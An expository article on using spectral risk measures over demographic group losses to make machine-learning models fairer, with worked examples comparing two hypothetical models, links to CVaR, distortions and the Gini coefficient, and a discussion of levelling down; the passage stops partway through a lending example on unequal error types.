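# Spectral risk measures over demographic groups as a way to make machine-learning models fairer

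## From average loss to a spectral risk measure over groups

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of losses in which each loss is weighted by its rank, and a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. It comes from finance, where the losses are amounts of money a portfolio may lose. In machine learning, a loss is a number measuring how bad a prediction is for one person. Some researchers have proposed taking the weighted average over demographic groups, so that the groups for which a model performs worst count for more than their share of the population.

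The proposal addresses a flaw in the usual training objective, which is to minimize average loss. A group that makes up 5% of the population has 5% of the weight in that average, so the model with the lowest average loss can still do badly on that group.

Acerbi (2001) introduced spectral risk measures for financial portfolios in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, and a journal article on them followed in 2002. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, then proposed applying risk measures to the losses of demographic groups. They worked out one case, conditional value at risk, and listed spectral measures among the topics for future work. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) studied the spectral family in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, a long mathematical paper with a few experiments at the end, some of them on groups. They point out that economists and insurance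 mathematicians had already arrived at the same family in other ways, and the earliest example they list is from 1987.

The idea has since entered the general optimisation literature, where the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with pioneering the use of a risk measure to even out a classifier's performance across subgroups. Work on variants continues in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), which treats the ordinary average as the simplest member of a wide class of rules for combining errors.

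### Loss, group loss and the two averages

A predictor is a rule f that takes a person's features X (income, say, or past repayments) and returns a prediction f(X). The true outcome is Y. A loss function ℓ compares the two and returns a number ℓ(Y, f(X)), which is zero or more, and higher is worse. The simplest example is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Standard training looks for the predictor with the smallest expected loss over the whole population:

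L(f) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ]

Now let S stand for the group a person belongs to, by gender or race for example. The group loss of group s is the average loss among its members:

L_s(f) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) | S = s ]

Williamson and Menon call this quantity the subgroup risk. With the zero-one loss it is simply the group's error rate. If group s makes up a share p_s of the population, the overall average loss is the average of the group losses, each weighted by its share:

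L(f) = E_S[ E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) | S ] ] = Σ p_s · L_s(f)

So the average loss contains two averages. The inner expectation averages over the people within each group to give the group loss, and the outer expectation averages these losses over the groups. The two-stage formula gives the same number as the one-stage formula, but it shows that a developer could replace the outer expectation with another way of combining the group losses.

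Two hypothetical models illustrate this. The population has four groups, and both models happen to do best on the largest group and worst on the smallest.

| Group | Share of population | Group loss, Model A | Group loss, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The outer expectation for Model A is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.142. For Model B it is 0.065 + 0.045 + 0.0255 + 0.011 = 0.1465. If the loss is zero-one and the population is 10,000 people, Model A makes 1,420 mistakes and Model B makes 1,465. A developer who minimises average loss therefore chooses A, which makes 45 fewer mistakes. But in Group 4, which has 500 members, A makes 200 mistakes and B makes 110.

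Williamson and Menon propose keeping the inner expectation and replacing the outer one with a risk measure R, so that training minimises R applied to the group losses. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that keeping the inner expectation treats the members of a group as fungible. Each person counts as if he or she bore the group's average loss, and differences within the group are ignored. Replacing the outer expectation can therefore change only how differences between groups affect the result. The 2026 paper on multi-class problems also allows a risk measure in place of the inner expectation.

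### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

Spectral measures work on sorted losses, and quantiles are the standard way to describe them. If we assign each person their group's loss and line everyone up from lowest loss to highest, the quantile Q(q) is the loss of the person a fraction q of the way along the line. More exactly, Q(q) is the smallest number x such that at least a fraction q of the population has a group loss of x or less.

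Model A's quantile function is a step function. It equals 0.10 for q up to 0.5, 0.14 from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.20 from 0.8 to 0.95, and 0.40 from 0.95 to 1. Each step's width is a group's share of the population and its height is that group's loss, so the area under the function is the average loss, 0.142.

A single quantile, which banks call value at risk, could summarize the group losses. It marks where the bad tail begins but does not measure how bad the tail is. At q = 0.9, the quantile for Model A is 0.20, and it would still be 0.20 if Group 4's loss rose from 0.40 to 0.90.

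Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the tail instead. At level α, which lies between 0 and 1, it is the average loss of the worst-off share 1 − α of the population:

CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ from α to 1 of Q(q) dq

At α = 0.8 the tail is the worst-off fifth of the population, which in the example is all of Groups 3 and 4. The average loss over this tail is (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.25 for Model A and (0.15 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.22) / 0.20 = 0.1825 for Model B, so B is clearly the better model by this measure.

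When the level α is 0, the tail is the entire population and CVaR is the mean loss. As α approaches 1, CVaR becomes the worst-group loss, the largest of the group losses, which is 0.40 for A and 0.22 for B. With a finite number of groups, CVaR reaches this value before α reaches 1. In the example, CVaR equals the worst-group loss for any α of 0.95 or more, because the tail then fits inside Group 4.

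The tail can also include only part of a group. At α = 0.9 it holds all of Group 4 and an equal number of people from Group 3, so CVaR for Model A is the average of 0.40 and 0.20, which is 0.30. Many texts, including Williamson and Menon's, use a shorthand that writes CVaR as the average of the losses above the quantile. Here the quantile is 0.20 and the only loss above it is 0.40, so the shorthand wrongly gives 0.40, while the integral gives 0.30. Williamson and Menon say in a footnote that they ignore this subtlety. Acerbi reserves the name "expected shortfall" for the integral, and notes that the conditional average lacks some of the properties one wants from a risk measure unless the distribution is continuous. The distribution of losses over a handful of groups is never continuous, so the integral is the right version to use.

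The original papers also use conflicting conventions. Acerbi records profits rather than losses, so his bad outcomes are the low values, and his α is the size of the tail. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, give compact definitions in terms of losses, with a tail of size 1 − α. Williamson and Menon use this second convention for most of their paper, but their formula for equally sized groups averages the nα largest of n group losses, when under their own definition it should average the n(1 − α) largest.

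### The spectral risk measure

CVaR has a rather blunt shape. Everyone in the tail counts equally, and everyone outside it counts for nothing. In the example, CVaR at 0.8 would not register any change in the losses of Groups 1 and 2, four fifths of the population, as long as both stayed below the losses of the other two. A spectral risk measure replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a weighting function w(q), called the spectrum, that can vary along the whole line:

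R_w = ∫ from 0 to 1 of w(q) · Q(q) dq

The spectrum w(q) must be non-negative, never decrease as q goes from 0 (the best-off) to 1 (the worst-off), and integrate to 1. Setting w(q) = 1 for all q gives the ordinary average. CVaR at level α sets w to 0 below α and 1/(1 − α) above it, so at α = 0.8 each person in the worst-off fifth has five times the weight they have in the ordinary average.

Acerbi proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for R_w to be a coherent risk measure, a notion Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced in finance in the late 1990s. Applied to losses, coherence has four requirements. If every loss is at least as high as before, the measure must not fall. If every loss rises by the same constant, the measure must rise by that constant. If every loss doubles, the measure must double. And the measure of a sum of two sets of losses must not exceed the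 sum of their separate measures, a property called subadditivity.

Doubling every group's loss doubles R_w whatever the weights, since R_w is a weighted sum of losses. Each of the other requirements corresponds to one condition on w. The spectrum must be nonnegative, because if it were negative over some interval, R_w could improve when a group became worse off. It must also integrate to 1, because if it integrated to 0.9, R_w would rise by only 0.09 when every group's loss rose by 0.1.

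Subadditivity rules out a decreasing spectrum. Suppose two groups are of equal size, and the better-off group gets weight 0.6 and the worse-off group 0.4. One fault gives the first group a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0, and another fault does the reverse. Each fault alone scores 0.4, but together they give both groups a loss of 1 and score 1, which is more than 0.4 + 0.4. If the weights are swapped, each fault scores 0.6 and the pair still scores 1, which is less than 1.2. Acerbi's proof uses a similar, slightly larger example, and he summarizes the result as "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". For a bank, subadditivity means that spreading money over several assets is never penalized. For groups, Williamson and Menon give a different reason to require it, which is that without it one could lower the measured risk just by splitting the population more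 finely.

The spectrum can have any shape that meets the three conditions. Acerbi states that financial reasoning alone does not single out a natural choice, and he treats the spectrum as an expression of an investor's personal attitude to risk. In the fairness setting, choosing the spectrum is an ethical decision.

### From the spectrum to a weight for each group

With a finite number of groups the integral turns into a short sum. Sort the groups from the lowest group loss to the highest, and write p₁, p₂ and so on for their shares in that order. Group k then occupies a slice of the line. The slice starts at P_{k−1}, the combined share of all the groups that are better off, and ends at P_k = P_{k−1} + p_k. Everyone in the slice has the same loss, so Q is constant there and comes out of the integral. What remains is the group's weight:

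W_k = ∫ from P_{k−1} to P_k of w(q) dq

R_w = W₁ · L₁ + W₂ · L₂ + … + W_n · L_n

The weights W_k add up to 1 because w integrates to 1. Dividing W_k by the group's share p_k gives the weight per person, which is 1 for every group under the ordinary average.

The spectrum w(q) = 2q rises in a straight line from 0 for the best-off person to 2 for the worst-off. Its integral from a to b is b² − a², so the group weights are differences of squares.

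| Group | Slice of the line | Weight W_k | Per-person weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5² − 0² = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.95² − 0.8² = 0.2625 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.95 to 1 | 1² − 0.95² = 0.0975 | 1.95 |

Half the population now has a quarter of the weight. Group 4's weight is nearly twice its share of the population, but still under a tenth because the group is so small. Group 2 has the largest weight.

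For Model A the spectral value is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.39 × 0.14 + 0.2625 × 0.20 + 0.0975 × 0.40 = 0.171. For Model B it is 0.25 × 0.13 + 0.39 × 0.15 + 0.2625 × 0.17 + 0.0975 × 0.22 = 0.157. Model B's value is lower, which reverses the earlier preference for Model A.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.142 | 0.1465 | A |
| Spectral measure, w(q) = 2q | 0.171 | 0.157 | B |
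| CVaR at level 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | B |
| Worst-group loss | 0.40 | 0.22 | B |

The average and the spectral risk measure rank A and B differently because they weight the same group losses differently. Switching from A to B raises the loss of Group 1 by 0.03 and of Group 2 by 0.01, and lowers the loss of Group 3 by 0.03 and of Group 4 by 0.18. Weighted by population share, the increases total 0.018 and the reductions 0.0135, so the average loss rises. Weighted by the spectrum, the increases total about 0.011 and the reductions about 0.025, so the spectral risk falls.

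A group's weight depends on the slice of the line it occupies. If a third model did worst on the group that makes up half the population, that group would occupy the slice from 0.5 to 1 and have a weight of 0.75. The risk measure depends only on the groups' losses and shares, not their names, a property known as law invariance. If two groups have equal losses, their order doesn't matter, since their combined weight multiplies the same loss either way.

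Fröhlich and Williamson note that the measure with spectrum 2q, known in finance as MaxVar, is the expected value of the larger of two independent random draws. For groups, this means picking two people at random, looking up the group loss of each, and keeping the higher one. The chance that neither comes from Group 4 is 0.95², so the chance that the higher loss is Group 4's is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which matches the weight in the table. With more than two draws, the measure puts more weight on the worst-off.

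### The same measure as a mixture of CVaRs

Acerbi did not start from the spectrum. He started from expected shortfall, asked what else one could build by averaging expected shortfalls at different levels, and found the spectrum on the way. The two descriptions are equivalent. A spectrum climbs from left to right, and every small rise dw at some level α lifts the weight of everybody beyond α by the same amount. Such a rise adds a rectangle of height dw and width 1 − α, which is the shape of a CVaR spectrum, with total weight (1 − α) dw. Add up the rectangles, together with the height w(0) from which the spectrum starts, and the result is a mixture:

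R_w = w(0) · mean + ∫ (1 − α) · CVaR_α dw(α)

When w(q) = 2q, the starting height is zero and the mixture has density 2(1 − α) at level α, so it includes every level but gives lower levels more weight.

The simplest mixture combines the mean with one CVaR, and Fröhlich and Williamson use it in their experiments alongside plain CVaR. With half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at 0.8, the spectrum is 0.5 for the better-off four fifths of the population and 3 for the rest. The mixture's value is 0.5 × 0.142 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.196 for Model A and 0.1645 for Model B. Unlike CVaR alone, it responds to every group's loss.

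Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that, under technical conditions, one can obtain every law-invariant coherent risk measure by taking a set of CVaR mixtures and using whichever gives the highest value. A spectral measure needs only one mixture, but some coherent measures, such as the Dutch risk measure, need more than one. The Dutch measure replaces every loss below the mean with the mean and then averages, which gives 0.1636 for Model A and 0.15475 for Model B. For A, a mixture with weight 0.8 on the mean and 0.2 on CVaR at 0.8 gives the same value. For B, the mixture is half mean and half CVaR at 0.5. Because the weights change with the model being judged, no single spectrum can reproduce the Dutch measure. With a spectral measure, a developer can write the curve down before seeing any model. Fröhlich and Williamson prefer the spectral family partly because it is easy to interpret in this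 way.

### The same measure as a distortion of population shares

Insurance mathematicians arrived at the third form. It describes a spectral measure by its distortion φ(t), the total weight on the worst-off share t of the population:

φ(t) = ∫ from 1 − t to 1 of w(q) dq

The distortion φ rises from φ(0) = 0 to φ(1) = 1, and its slope at t is w(1 − t). Since w never decreases towards the worst-off end, φ is concave and climbs fastest at the start. The ordinary average has φ(t) = t. CVaR at level α has φ(t) = t/(1 − α) until φ reaches 1, where it stays. The spectrum 2q has φ(t) = 2t − t², so the worst-off 5% has weight 0.0975, the worst-off 20% has 0.36 and the worst-off half has 0.75. A group's weight is the difference between the values of φ at its two boundaries, so Group 3 has weight 0.36 − 0.0975 = 0.2625. Bäuerle and Glauner count weight from the best-off end instead, which would give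 the convex curve q² for the same spectrum.

The spectral value can be calculated in layers using the distortion φ. Under Model A, everyone has a loss of at least 0.10. Half the population has at least another 0.04, a fifth has at least 0.06 on top of that, and a twentieth has a further 0.20. Multiplying each layer by the share of people who bear it and adding the results gives the mean, 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.142. Replacing each share t with φ(t) gives 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.06 × 0.36 + 0.20 × 0.0975 = 0.171, the same spectral value as before. An insurer who prices a policy this way charges for a rare, high layer of damage as though it were more common than the data suggest, and so collects more than the expected claim.

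φ(t) is the value of the measure when a share t of the population bears a loss of 1 and everyone else bears none. If a developer skipped the groups and applied the measure to individuals under the zero-one loss, each person's loss would be either 1 or 0, and the share with a loss of 1 would be the overall error rate. With w(q) = 2q, the measure would be φ(0.142) = 0.264 for Model A and φ(0.1465) = 0.272 for Model B, so Model A would be ahead again. No other spectrum would put B ahead, because φ never falls as the error rate rises. With right-or-wrong predictions, the case for Model B therefore depends entirely on averaging within the groups first. With a loss that takes many values, the individual version could differ more from the average. Fröhlich and Williamson also test the individual version, for cases where the relevant groups are unknown.

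## Why less spread between groups is preferred, and where the preference stops

Model B has a higher average loss than Model A, but its group losses are closer together, and every spectral measure computed so far except the average gives it the lower value. In general, when two models have the same average loss, no spectral measure gives a higher value to the one whose group losses are less spread out.

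### Moving loss from one group to another

Suppose a developer changes a model so that a worse-off group j has less loss and a better-off group i has more, while the overall average stays where it was. Let δ be the amount moved, measured as a contribution to the overall average. Group j makes up a share p_j of the population, so its group loss falls by δ/p_j, and group i's rises by δ/p_i. Each group loss enters the spectral measure multiplied by the group's weight W. The fall therefore lowers the measure by δ · W_j/p_j, and the rise adds δ · W_i/p_i. The ratio W/p is the per-person weight, written c here, so the net effect is:

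change in R_w = −δ · (c_j − c_i)

A group's per-person weight is the average height of the spectrum over the group's part of the line. The spectrum never falls towards the worse-off end, so the worse-off group's weight, c_j, is at least as large as the better-off group's weight, c_i, and the transfer cannot raise the measure.

Under Model A and the spectrum w(q) = 2q, the per-person weights for Groups 1 to 4 are 0.5, 1.3, 1.75 and 1.95. In a population of 10,000, moving 50 mistakes from Group 4 to Group 1 gives δ = 0.005. Group 4's loss drops from 0.40 to 0.30 across its 500 members, and Group 1's loss rises from 0.10 to 0.11 across its 5,000. The measure falls by 0.005 × (1.95 − 0.5) = 0.00725, from 0.1711 to about 0.1639. Moving the same 50 mistakes from Group 4 to Group 3 would lower it by only 0.001, because those two groups have nearly the same per-person weight.

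The formula holds as long as the order of the groups stays the same. A larger transfer may move one group past another, but when their losses are equal, the two can swap places in the order without changing the measure, and the same argument then applies with the new weights. The measure stops falling once the two groups in the transfer have equal losses, because moving more loss would make them unequal again.

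### Comparing whole distributions

The reverse of such a transfer is a mean-preserving spread, which pushes losses further apart without changing their average. One set of group losses is a mean-preserving spread of another if both have the same average and the first set's CVaR is at least as high at every level α. Every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs, so its value cannot be lower for the more spread-out losses.

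Models A and B do not quite fit this description, because their averages differ. If Group 1's loss under B were 0.121 instead of 0.13, B's average would also be 0.142, and A would be a mean-preserving spread of B. B would then score better than A on every spectral measure except the plain average, on which they would tie.

Second-order stochastic dominance extends the comparison to unequal averages. In *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, Han, Wang and Wu (2023) define a loss X as at least as good as a loss Y if E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every increasing convex function u. "Increasing" means that more loss is worse, and "convex" means that each further unit of loss is at least as bad as the one before. Equivalently, X has a CVaR no higher than Y's at every level. Bäuerle and Glauner note that all spectral measures respect this ordering. *Distorted stochastic dominance* (2019) attributes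 to Levi and Wiener the converse result that, among measures that distort population shares, only those with a concave distortion respect it. The transfer argument shows why, because if the spectrum dipped somewhere, moving loss from a worse-off group on one side of the dip to a better-off group on the other would raise the measure.

For the original Models A and B, the CVaRs cross:

| Tail (worst-off share) | Level α | CVaR, Model A | CVaR, Model B |
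|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.400 | 0.220 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.1825 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.184 | 0.163 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.142 | 0.1465 |

Neither model dominates the other, so their ranking depends on the spectrum. A can rank ahead of B only if the mixture gives some weight to levels below 0.15, and even then a small weight on high levels is enough to put B ahead. For instance, in a mixture of the average and CVaR at 0.8, B has the lower value when CVaR's share exceeds 6.25%.

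### Average plus deviation

Williamson and Menon came to risk measures from a different starting point. They call a predictor perfectly fair if every group has the same group loss, and approximately fair if some measure of deviation D, applied to the group losses, is small. They then minimise the average loss plus the deviation:

R = E + D

Any spectral measure R splits in this way into the average E and a deviation D = R − E. For the spectrum 2q, the measure is 0.142 + 0.029 for Model A and 0.1465 + 0.011 for Model B. Switching from A to B raises the average by 0.0045 and lowers the deviation by about 0.0185.

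Williamson and Menon list seven axioms for R, four of which determine how it treats spread. Aversity requires R to exceed the average whenever the group losses are not all equal, so R penalizes any departure from perfect fairness. Every spectral measure except the plain average satisfies this axiom. Translation invariance, which coherence also requires, means that adding a constant to every loss leaves the deviation (R minus the average) unchanged, so a gap of 0.1 gets the same penalty whether the losses are 0.05 and 0.15 or 0.55 and 0.65.

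Convexity requires that a mixture of models never score worse than the average of the models in it. Suppose there are two equal groups and two models. The first model has a loss of 1 on one group and 0 on the other, and the second model has the reverse. Under the spectrum 2q, each model scores 0.75. If a coin toss decides which model handles each person, both groups have an expected loss of 0.5, and the mixture scores 0.5.

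Monotonicity, which keeps R from falling when losses rise, puts a ceiling on the deviation:

D(Z) ≤ sup Z − E(Z)

Z stands for the group losses and sup Z for the largest of them, so the average plus the deviation must not exceed the worst-group loss. If it did, a developer could lower R by raising every group's loss to that of the worst group, since the deviation would then be zero and R would equal the worst-group loss. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and two colleagues, who worked out the pairing of risk and deviation measures for finance, found that the pairing is one-to-one only under a range condition of this kind. A spectral measure always meets the condition, because a weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest one.

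### The Gini coefficient as a special case

For the spectrum 2q the deviation is a familiar quantity. Economists use the Gini coefficient G to summarise inequality of income. One definition, which *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) gives, is half the expected absolute difference between two random draws, divided by the mean. The measure with spectrum 2q is the expected value of the larger of two draws, and the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference:

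max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

Taking expectations, the first term becomes the mean μ and the second becomes μG. So:

R = μ · (1 + G)

Quantiles lead to the same result. *Transform orders and stochastic monotonicity of statistical functionals* (2021) gives the Gini coefficient, G, as the average of the sorted values weighted by 2q − 1, divided by their mean. Since 2q = 1 + (2q − 1), the spectrum 2q gives a risk equal to the mean × (1 + G). Here G is calculated over a population in which each person is assigned their group's loss. It is about 0.205 for Model A and 0.072 for Model B, so the risks are 0.142 × 1.205 = 0.171 and 0.1465 × 1.072 = 0.157.

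Minimising G alone would be a bad idea because G can fall when every group's loss rises. If every group loss in Model A rose by 0.5, the differences between groups would stay the same, but the mean would be 0.642 and G would fall to about 0.045. The product μ(1 + G) would rise by exactly 0.5. The Gini deviation μG, used alone, has a similar fault. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) gives the deviation's distortion as t(1 − t), so if a share t of the population has a loss of 1 and the rest have none, the deviation grows until t reaches one half, then shrinks to zero as t approaches 1. *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) notes that no measure of variability has a distortion that only rises.

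The 2023 paper also considers the mean plus γ times the Gini deviation, a form that insurers use to set premiums. For group losses, its spectrum is 1 + γ(2q − 1), which starts at 1 − γ for the best-off person. Monotonicity requires the spectrum to be non-negative, so the heaviest Gini penalty it allows for groups of any size is γ = 1, which gives the spectrum 2q. At γ = 0.5 the spectrum runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so everyone keeps at least half the weight they have in the ordinary average.

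### With two groups, only the gap matters

Many fairness studies compare just two groups, such as men and women. Let p be the population share of whichever group is worse off. Its weight is φ(p), the distortion at p, and the other group has the rest. The spectral measure is then:

R = mean + (φ(p) − p) · gap

where the gap is the difference between the two group losses. All that remains of the spectrum is a single number, φ(p) − p. For two equal groups it lies between 0, which gives the average, and 0.5, which gives the worst-group loss.

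Very different spectra can therefore give the same result for two equal groups. For example, the spectrum 2q and CVaR at level 1/3 both have φ(0.5) = 0.75, so both equal the mean plus a quarter of the gap and cannot be distinguished by an experiment on two such groups. If the groups are unequal in size, the multiple of the gap added to the mean can depend on which group is worse off. With shares of 30% and 70%, CVaR at 1/3 adds 0.15 times the gap when the smaller group is worse off and 0.30 times when the larger one is. The spectrum 2q adds 0.21 times the gap in both cases.

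The shape of the spectrum starts to matter with three groups, because it also determines the middle group's weight. Take three equal groups and two models with group losses of (0.10, 0.10, 0.40) and (0.08, 0.22, 0.30). Both average 0.20. CVaR at 1/3 averages the two worse-off groups and gives 0.25 and 0.26, so the first model is better by that measure. The spectrum 2q weights the groups by 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 and gives 0.267 and 0.249, so the second model is better. Neither set of losses is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so the transfer argument does not settle which model is better. Compared with the first model, the second lowers the worst-off group's loss by 0.10 and the best-off group's by 0.02, but raises the middle group's by 0.12.

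### Why not simply penalise the standard deviation?

A more obvious penalty is λ times the standard deviation of the group losses, where the developer chooses λ. Like a spectral measure, it favors the model with less spread between groups when two models have the same average loss, but it can rank them badly when their averages differ.

Consider two groups of equal size with losses of 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so an objective that adds λ times the standard deviation to the mean equals 0.5 + 0.5λ. If the first group's loss rises to 1, the objective becomes 1. For any λ above 1, this is a lower value, even though the first group is worse off and the second has gained nothing. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "levelling down" for reducing a disparity by making the better-off worse off, with no gain to anyone. A spectral measure is monotone, so it cannot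 fall in such a case.

The same thing can happen on a small scale in the running example. Under the standard-deviation objective, a group's per-person weight is 1 plus λ times its signed distance from the mean, in standard deviations. In Model A the standard deviation is about 0.069, and Group 1 is about 0.61 standard deviations below the mean. With λ = 2, its per-person weight is 1 − 1.22 = −0.22. If the model made 50 extra mistakes in Group 1 and nothing else changed, the objective would improve from 0.2793 to 0.2785.

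The largest safe λ depends on the size of the smallest group. The limit is tightest when the smallest group is better off than all the others and the others are equally well off. If the smallest group's share of the population is p, the objective is then monotone only for λ up to √(p/(1 − p)). That limit is 1 for two groups of equal size but about 0.23 when the smallest group is 5% of the population. A theorem by Han and colleagues implies that no positive λ is safe if groups can be arbitrarily small.

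The standard-deviation objective is convex, so Williamson and Menon are mistaken when they remark that it is not a fairness risk measure because it fails convexity. For two equal groups, the standard deviation is half the absolute gap, and the absolute value is a convex function. In general, the standard deviation of a weighted average of two sets of group losses is never more than the same weighted average of their standard deviations, and Han and colleagues list the standard deviation among the convex deviation measures. The objective can fail monotonicity, but not with two equal groups and λ between 0 and 1. In that case it equals the mean plus λ/2 times the absolute gap, which is a spectral measure.

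Non-monotone measures still have a practical drawback, because a convex function of the group losses is certain to give a convex training problem only if it is also monotone. The difference between two convex losses, for example, need not be convex. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that the variance is also not subadditive, and that it penalises losses below the average as well as above it, although only those above are a concern.

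Some penalties that are not spectral also satisfy monotonicity. Han and colleagues show that a developer may apply an increasing function g to the deviation before adding it to the mean, provided that g starts at zero and never rises faster than its argument (the deviation must first be scaled to respect the ceiling). For example, a developer could ignore a Gini deviation of up to 0.01 and penalize only the excess. Model B, whose deviation is just above 0.01, would then have almost no penalty, while Model A would still have one of about 0.019.

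### Losses outside the tail

Monotonicity prevents an objective from improving when some groups become worse off and none gains, but it does not guarantee that the objective gets worse. Under CVaR at 0.8, which counts only the worst-off fifth of the population, Group 1's loss in Model A could double from 0.10 to 0.20 and the objective would stay at 0.25. The average loss would rise from 0.142 to 0.192, which means 500 more mistakes in a population of 10,000, and the deviation would fall by the same 0.05, from 0.108 to 0.058. A developer who looked only at the deviation would see a large improvement. The problem is bigger still with the worst-group loss, which would not change even if every other group's loss in Model A rose to 0.40.

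A strictly positive spectrum prevents this by giving every group some weight. For the same change, the half-and-half mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.8 rises from 0.196 to 0.221, and the measure with spectrum 2q rises from 0.171 to 0.214. The spectrum 2q is zero only at q = 0, so even the best-off group has a positive weight, though it can be tiny. If a group of 5% were the best off, its per-person weight would be 0.05, and harm to it would raise the measure by a twentieth as much as it raises the ordinary average. Mixing in a fixed share of the mean keeps every group's per-person weight from falling below that share.

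A group with positive weight can still be made worse off so that another group gains. Switching from Model A to Model B leaves Groups 1 and 2, four fifths of the population, worse off. The switch still counts as an improvement under the spectrum 2q, and it is not levelling down, because the two groups with the highest losses gain. Whether their gain justifies making Groups 1 and 2 worse off depends on how steep the spectrum should be, which the preference for less spread does not determine.

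### The levelling-down critique of fair machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell make the general case against levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that most work in the field defines fairness as a small gap between groups with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Under that definition, it doesn't matter whether a developer closes the gap by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off one. In their example of cancer screening, levelling down can mean missing more tumours in one group because the system already misses too many in another. They describe the outcome as strict egalitarianism by default. Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, so they can see some good in a change that harms one person and helps no one. Prioritarians care about benefits to the worse off and see no value in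 equality itself.

Spectral measures fall between these positions. Like prioritarianism, they give more weight to the losses of the worse off. But the weight depends on a group's rank, and so on how other groups are doing, which is closer to egalitarianism. This egalitarian element shows in the deviation term, which levelling down lowers, but monotonicity ensures that the average loss rises by at least as much. Someone who uses a spectral measure is like a pluralist who values both equality and low losses, but never lets equality outweigh a harm that benefits nobody.

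A spectral measure as a whole therefore does not favour levelling down, although the deviation by itself does. Under Williamson and Menon's definition, a model that fails every group equally is perfectly fair, and only the average-loss term keeps their method from choosing it. A weaker objection applies to CVaR and the worst-group loss, which permit levelling down outside the tail but do not favour it.

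The critique also concerns performance on new data, where spectral measures have no special protection. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties added to the loss. It used CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, with groups defined by gender. The gaps shrank, but all the existing methods lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one already worse off. This goes beyond ordinary levelling down, in which the worst-off group at least keeps what it had.

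Their explanation is that a large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so every group's training loss is close to zero, leaving a fairness penalty no gap to reduce. The gap appears only on new images, where it reflects how well the network generalises to each group. Common fairness measures also fail to detect the damage, because a classifier that guesses at random satisfies them perfectly. The same reasoning applies to a spectral objective. If all the group losses are zero in training, so is every weighted average of them, and monotonicity on the training data does not constrain losses on new data.

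Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error of its worst-performing group, which is the limiting case of the spectral family, and collecting more data for that group. They also tried an adaptive method that generates synthetic images for whichever group is doing worst on held-out data. With two groups, accuracy improved slightly both overall and for the worse-off group. With four groups, defined by gender and by whether the feature to be predicted was present, there was a trade-off like the switch from Model A to Model B. On average over 32 prediction tasks, with 160,000 training images, the method raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

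Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose a different remedy called minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach a set level of performance for every group. A spectral measure has no such threshold. It ranks Model B above Model A, but both models would fail if the application required an error rate of at most 20% in each group, since B is still wrong for 22% of Group 4.

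## Choosing the loss on which groups are compared

A spectral risk measure uses only the group losses, so it can even out differences between groups only in what the loss measures. Under Williamson and Menon's definition, a predictor is perfectly fair "with respect to" a particular loss, and it may be very unfair with respect to another. Research on new ways of combining losses often leaves the loss itself open, as Holland and Tanabe (2021) do in the survey *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, so the developer has to choose it separately.

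### Equal error rates, unequal errors

With the zero-one loss, equal group losses mean equal error rates. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, call equal group losses "risk parity". They note that the US standards agency NIST implicitly used this criterion when it found that facial recognition systems misidentified Black people 5 to 10 times as often as white people.

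An error rate combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose a bank lends to the applicants its model expects to repay. It has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group would repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused | 20 | 80 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 80 | 20 |
| Error rate (the group loss) | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate (refused, of those who would repay) | 4% | 16% |
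| False-positive rate (approved, of those who would not) | 16% | 4% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |

The group losses are equal, so every spectral measure equals 0.10 and the deviation is zero. Yet the bank turns away creditworthy applicants four times as often in Group 2.

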